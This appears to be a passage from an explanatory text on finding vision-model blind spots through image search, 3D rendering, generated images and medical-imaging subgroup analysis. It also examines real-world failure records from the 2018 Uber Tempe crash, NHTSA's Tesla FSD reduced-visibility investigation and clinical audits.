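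Domino looks much better in Johnson and colleagues' study, where people wrote the descriptions and the model was weaker. The groups it finds may therefore be more useful than the descriptions it generates for them. A strong classifier also makes fewer errors on a standard test set, so any clustering algorithm has fewer to group. AdaVision avoids this problem by searching a much larger collection of images.

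The failure rates apply to the pictures that CLIP retrieves, not to ordinary use. These pictures tend to be typical examples of the description. CLIP is less reliable for long descriptions with several relations, and collections of web photographs are a poor source of medical or satellite images.

Retraining ViT-H/14 on 600 of the AdaVision images raised its accuracy on new images of the same kinds from 72.6% to 91.2%, without reducing its accuracy on ImageNet. However, training on 600 ordinary images of the same objects raised accuracy on those new images to 82.5%, so more than half of the improvement didn't depend on finding the failures.

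### Rendering scenes with 3DB

Photographs that fit the same description still differ in many ways. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) instead uses computer graphics to change one property at a time. The tester supplies a 3D model of an object and chooses what to vary, such as its angle, size, surface or background. The software renders the scenes and records the classifier's predictions.

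Researchers noticed that a ResNet-18 recognised a coffee mug less often when the inside was visible. They suspected that it relied on seeing coffee there, as in most training photographs, so they rendered the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The classifier gave the same answer for every mixture from only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, and adding milk made "cup" or "pill bottle" more likely. The classifier was relying on a feature that usually accompanies mugs, but it may still have detected the mug itself, and "cup" is hardly a mistake.

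To test whether such results apply outside the simulation, Leclerc and colleagues took several real objects and recreated ten rendered scenes of each in a studio, five that the classifier had gotten right and five that it had gotten wrong. Whether it was right or wrong on photographs of these scenes matched the simulation 85% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, whose reflections are hard to simulate.

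A rendered object can also be hard to recognise for reasons unrelated to the condition under test. The classifier recognised the 3D mug only 13.4% of the time and the bowl 17.5%, even against a plain white background and from an easy angle. For ImageNet photographs of the same classes, the rates were 42% and 84%. The rendering, the empty background or the shape of that bowl could be responsible. A tester should choose objects that the model recognises reliably in a simple scene before blaming a failure on a busy background or an unusual angle.

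### Generating images, and checking what they show

Image generators can produce scenes that are rare in photographs and hard to model in 3D. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (2022) uses one to automate the whole search for failures. The generator makes many pictures of an object, and a captioning model describes groups of pictures that the classifier mislabels. One caption describes a fly in focus on a yellow flower against a blurred green background. The generator then makes new pictures from each caption, and the classifier's failure rate on them shows whether the caption identifies a real weakness.

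Gao and colleagues report that groups found with AdaVision had failure rates orders of magnitude higher than groups found by this method. The AdaVision rates were 28.5% and 56.9%, so the others must have been well below 1%.

At such low rates, faulty pictures can outnumber real failures. Suppose a generator makes 10,000 pictures of flies, and 2% of them contain no recognisable fly. If the classifier misses 0.3% of the flies that are present, it will make about 29 real errors, but the tester will also count up to 200 correct answers as errors. The problem is worse if an unusual caption produces more faulty pictures than a simple one, because the difference in failure rates would then look like a blind spot.

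*Beyond Pixel Diffs* (2026) documents the same problem in generated pairs of web pages that are supposed to differ in a stated way. The most common fault was that the language model had edited the page's code as described, but the change didn't appear in the rendered images. The researchers had a person check every pair and kept only those whose description fully matched the visible change.

Faults in generated images can be hard to notice, however. Kamali, Chatzimparmpas and Nakamura (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, asked 50,444 people to distinguish 450 generated images from 149 real ones. People's accuracy depended on the complexity of the scene, the kinds of fault in the image and how long they could look at it, so a quick glance is not enough to check a generated image.

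The people who check the images shouldn't know how the model answered. If they look only at the failures, they will remove faulty images on which the model was marked wrong and keep those on which it was marked right, which makes the model look better than it is.

### Collapsed lungs, chest drains and the cause of a cluster

A confirmed slice shows where errors are concentrated but doesn't explain them. Wrong labels, ambiguous images and spurious cues (features that merely accompany a class) can produce the same kind of cluster as failed perception. One group that Spotlight found on ImageNet contained pictures of people at work, in which the official label could refer to the person, the task or some other object. The model may have detected everything in these pictures and still been marked wrong. Another group contained green plants, often with an animal hiding among them, and is a better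 candidate for a blind spot.

Medical images provide clearer examples, because specialists can go back and check what each image shows. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a network that detects conditions in chest X-rays, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The standard treatment is a tube called a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A radiologist who reviewed the network's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain.

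The researchers then labelled every pneumothorax (collapsed lung) case in the test set by whether it had a drain. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to an X-ray with a collapsed lung than to one without (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients already being treated. The network did worse on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

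Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for cases where a single label covers several groups on which the model performs differently. A simple clustering algorithm partly separated such groups. Only 17% of the X-rays in its high-error cluster showed a chest drain, compared with 84% in its low-error cluster. The algorithm failed to separate the known weak groups in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

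The drain is a spurious cue, but the network must also detect other signs of a collapsed lung, because its AUC of 0.77 without drains is well above chance. To measure how much the network depends on the drain, a tester could digitally remove the drain from an X-ray, leave the lung unchanged and compare the scores.

In the bone and joint X-rays, a network trained to separate normal from abnormal images had an AUC of 0.91 overall but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Wrong labels probably caused part of this gap. When a radiologist checked the labels, only 60% of the cases of this disease had been marked abnormal. Training on such labels teaches the network to overlook the disease, and during testing the network is marked wrong if it detects a case that was labelled normal.

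Missed hip fractures come closer to a failure of perception. Another network found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90% of subtle ones, which are also harder for people to see. The test included only 38 subtle fractures, so the 90% figure reflects about four misses. Subtle fractures made up only 6% of the total, so the network may have had too few examples to learn from.

Weak groups can also overlap, which makes it easy to blame the wrong one. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that networks classifying mammograms were more likely to miss abnormalities with architectural distortion, in which the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, even after accounting for breast density, race and age. Those three factors are therefore unlikely to explain the misses, but the distortion could still be too faint for the network to detect, or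 too rare in its training data. A threshold experiment could help separate these explanations by making the distortion gradually more obvious in the same image. If the network still missed it when it was unmistakable, faintness would not be the cause.

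## Failure records from vehicles and clinics in use

Crash reports, defect investigations and patient files document some of the failures of vision systems in use. These failures are real rather than staged, but the records are written to explain an accident or decide on a recall, not to test a vision model. They usually leave out information needed to trace a failure to the model.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

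On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street-lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h) with a human operator in the driver's seat. It carried eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar unit, which measures distance with laser light.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) played back the car's sensor data to work out what the software had registered. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

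| Seconds before impact | Sensor and label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar: vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Lidar: other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Lidar: vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Lidar: vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar: alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Lidar: bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Lidar: bicycle | Along the left lane |
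| 1.5 | Lidar: other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Lidar: bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software first detected the woman when she was more than 100 metres away and tracked her until the impact, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. It predicted an object's movement from its recent positions and an assumed goal. Her label kept changing, and each time it did, the software discarded her recent positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. It normally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane.

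The software could have predicted from her movement that she would cross if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian. When it instead kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to use her recent positions, it predicted that she would move along the left lane, parallel to the car. The NTSB attributes the failure to a design that made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

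### Why this was not a simple blind spot

The failure of Uber's system as a whole was closer to visual agnosia than to an absolute scotoma, because the system registered an object at the woman's position for more than five seconds. The comparison to agnosia is still loose, since part of the error came from the rules for predicting movement.

The camera software may still have had a blind spot. Every label in the timeline came from radar or lidar, but the system merged their data with the cameras' and gave some observations priority over others, so the cameras may have detected her without supplying the label. She becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, so the camera software may have had nothing to detect until then. The timeline doesn't show whether it detected her after that.

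Someone would have to run the camera software by itself on the recorded frames to settle the question. If it missed her, they could then vary her position, the lighting and the bicycle, as researchers did when they moved a traffic light around the image to confirm a detector's blind band.

### Other causes of the same crash

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. When the delay ended, the software calculated that its permitted braking could not prevent a collision. It therefore sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

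Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so reaching full braking took 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds. Even without the delay, braking for the last 1.2 seconds would have reduced the speed by only ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or about 8 mph. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have left the car about 48 metres to stop, and by the same arithmetic it needed about 42.

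The limits also mattered, because a different braking design could have made the crash much less severe even with the same perception. According to the police, the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. Braking that hard from 1.2 seconds before impact would have stopped it in about 21 metres, slightly less than the distance left, if the brakes had responded instantly.

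The NTSB attributed the Uber crash to the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. Its finding of probable cause does not mention the vision software. The operator looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash and for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor safety practices, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Anyone who searched accident records by official cause would find this crash under driver distraction.

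Uber's system also switched off Volvo's collision-avoidance system whenever Uber's was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. But the simulated sensors worked perfectly, so the results can't show whether Volvo's camera would have recognised her.

Uber claimed that its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). By then, Uber had changed how the system combined sensor data, made it keep an object's recent positions when the object's label changed, and allowed it to brake hard to reduce the force of an unavoidable crash. Even if the claim is right, better vision may have contributed little to the improvement.

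### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision. It uses only cameras to perceive the road, so there are fewer sensors to consider when tracing a failure. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and added software, called degradation detection, that is supposed to detect when camera visibility is too poor.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October 2024 after identifying four crashes in which a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (FSD) entered an area of sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. In one crash, the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

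By 18 March 2026, the count had reached nine crashes, and the number of deaths remained at one. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, and raised the number of vehicles covered from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million. The agency will also examine six more recent incidents, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

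NHTSA's description of the suspected defect changed between 2024 and 2026. *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), a letter to Tesla, defined it as a failure to fully detect reduced visibility or respond appropriately to it. The 2026 documents focus on whether the degradation detection system identifies the problem and warns the driver in time. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

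Tesla's replies revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD "lost track of or never detected" a vehicle ahead. If FSD lost track of the car, it must have detected it earlier, and the cause could be worsening glare or a fault in the tracking software. If it never detected the car, the glare may have erased the car from the image, in which case the camera failed and no model could have found it. A blind spot is a plausible explanation only if a person can see the car in the same frames. NHTSA has asked Tesla for crash videos with and without annotations, which would let investigators check this.

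### What the regulator wants to know

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a much more detailed letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Some of its questions resemble those a threshold experiment would answer. Tesla must give the greatest distance at which the system can detect an object, and separately the greatest distance at which it can classify one, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Where conditions vary in severity, Tesla must specify measures such as the density of the fog.

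Other questions concern the warning system:

- which kinds of reduced visibility it cannot recognise;
- how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it and the driver getting an alert;
- how often two versions of the detection software were right and wrong, counting false alarms as well as misses;
- what Tesla gave up in detection when it tried to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking.

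The last two questions matter because a warning system can avoid nearly all misses by sounding constantly. Uber added its one-second delay because of a similar concern about false alarms.

NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Even if the software detects poor visibility, a driver may miss a yellow alert with no chime. Another request concerns a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras.

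Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. The investigation was apparently still open that autumn, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described it as continuing. The agency has raised concerns about the system but has not announced a final finding that it is defective.

### What crash counts leave out

Nine crashes are weak evidence of how often FSD misses a vehicle, because nobody has published how often it detected one in similar conditions. The crash rate would be 9% if FSD had met 100 vehicles in severe glare, but 0.009% if it had met 100,000. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by vehicle model and driving mode, but not by visibility, so even a complete answer would not show how many vehicles FSD detected in such conditions.

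Uber's self-driving test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash there, but the NTSB report gives no count of the pedestrians they handled correctly away from crosswalks. The cars' crash records also gave little warning, because in 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle had hit the test car.

A miss may also leave no crash record if the driver brakes in time or the road is clear. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of crashes as well. Seven of the agency's nine crashes came from media coverage or from reports under a standing federal order, and the other two came from the manufacturer. The count also depends on how close to the crash FSD must have been active. The 2024 letter covered crashes in which FSD was active at any time from 30 seconds before the crash, while the 2026 letter shortened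 this to 15 seconds.

Outsiders sometimes can't establish which software was running. Hill and Parkinson (2026) report in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn about such cases. In October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of a California freeway and hit a parked patrol car. According to Digital Trends, the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed it was active.

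The software also keeps changing. Tesla began to update its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis suggests that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) describes a newer version, released to early users in November 2026, with a different vision encoder. Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions, but testing the new encoder can't show what an older one missed in 2023.

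### Counting misses in clinical records

Clinical records can avoid some of these problems. If a hospital keeps its scans and the software's original output, an auditor can take every patient who turned out to have a disease and count the cases the software detected and those it missed. Radiologists can then mark the location, size and type of each abnormality.

Interpreting the misses requires knowing about the successful detections too. Suppose software for reading mammograms missed 40 of 400 cancers, and 24 of the missed cancers were near the chest wall. If 60 of the 400 cancers were in that area, the software missed 40% of them, compared with about 5% elsewhere, which suggests that it is weaker near the chest wall. If 240 were there, it missed 10% in both places, and the misses cluster near the chest wall only because most of the cancers were there.

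The audit still includes only cancers that doctors eventually found, so a cancer that both the software and the doctors missed would not appear among the 400. A tumour diagnosed two years later may not have been visible on the original scan, so radiologists need to reread that scan without knowing the outcome. They may also have to add details that the hospital never recorded, such as the presence of chest drains, which concealed one network's weakness on untreated collapsed lungs. If the supplier updated the software during the period, the auditor should count each version's results separately.
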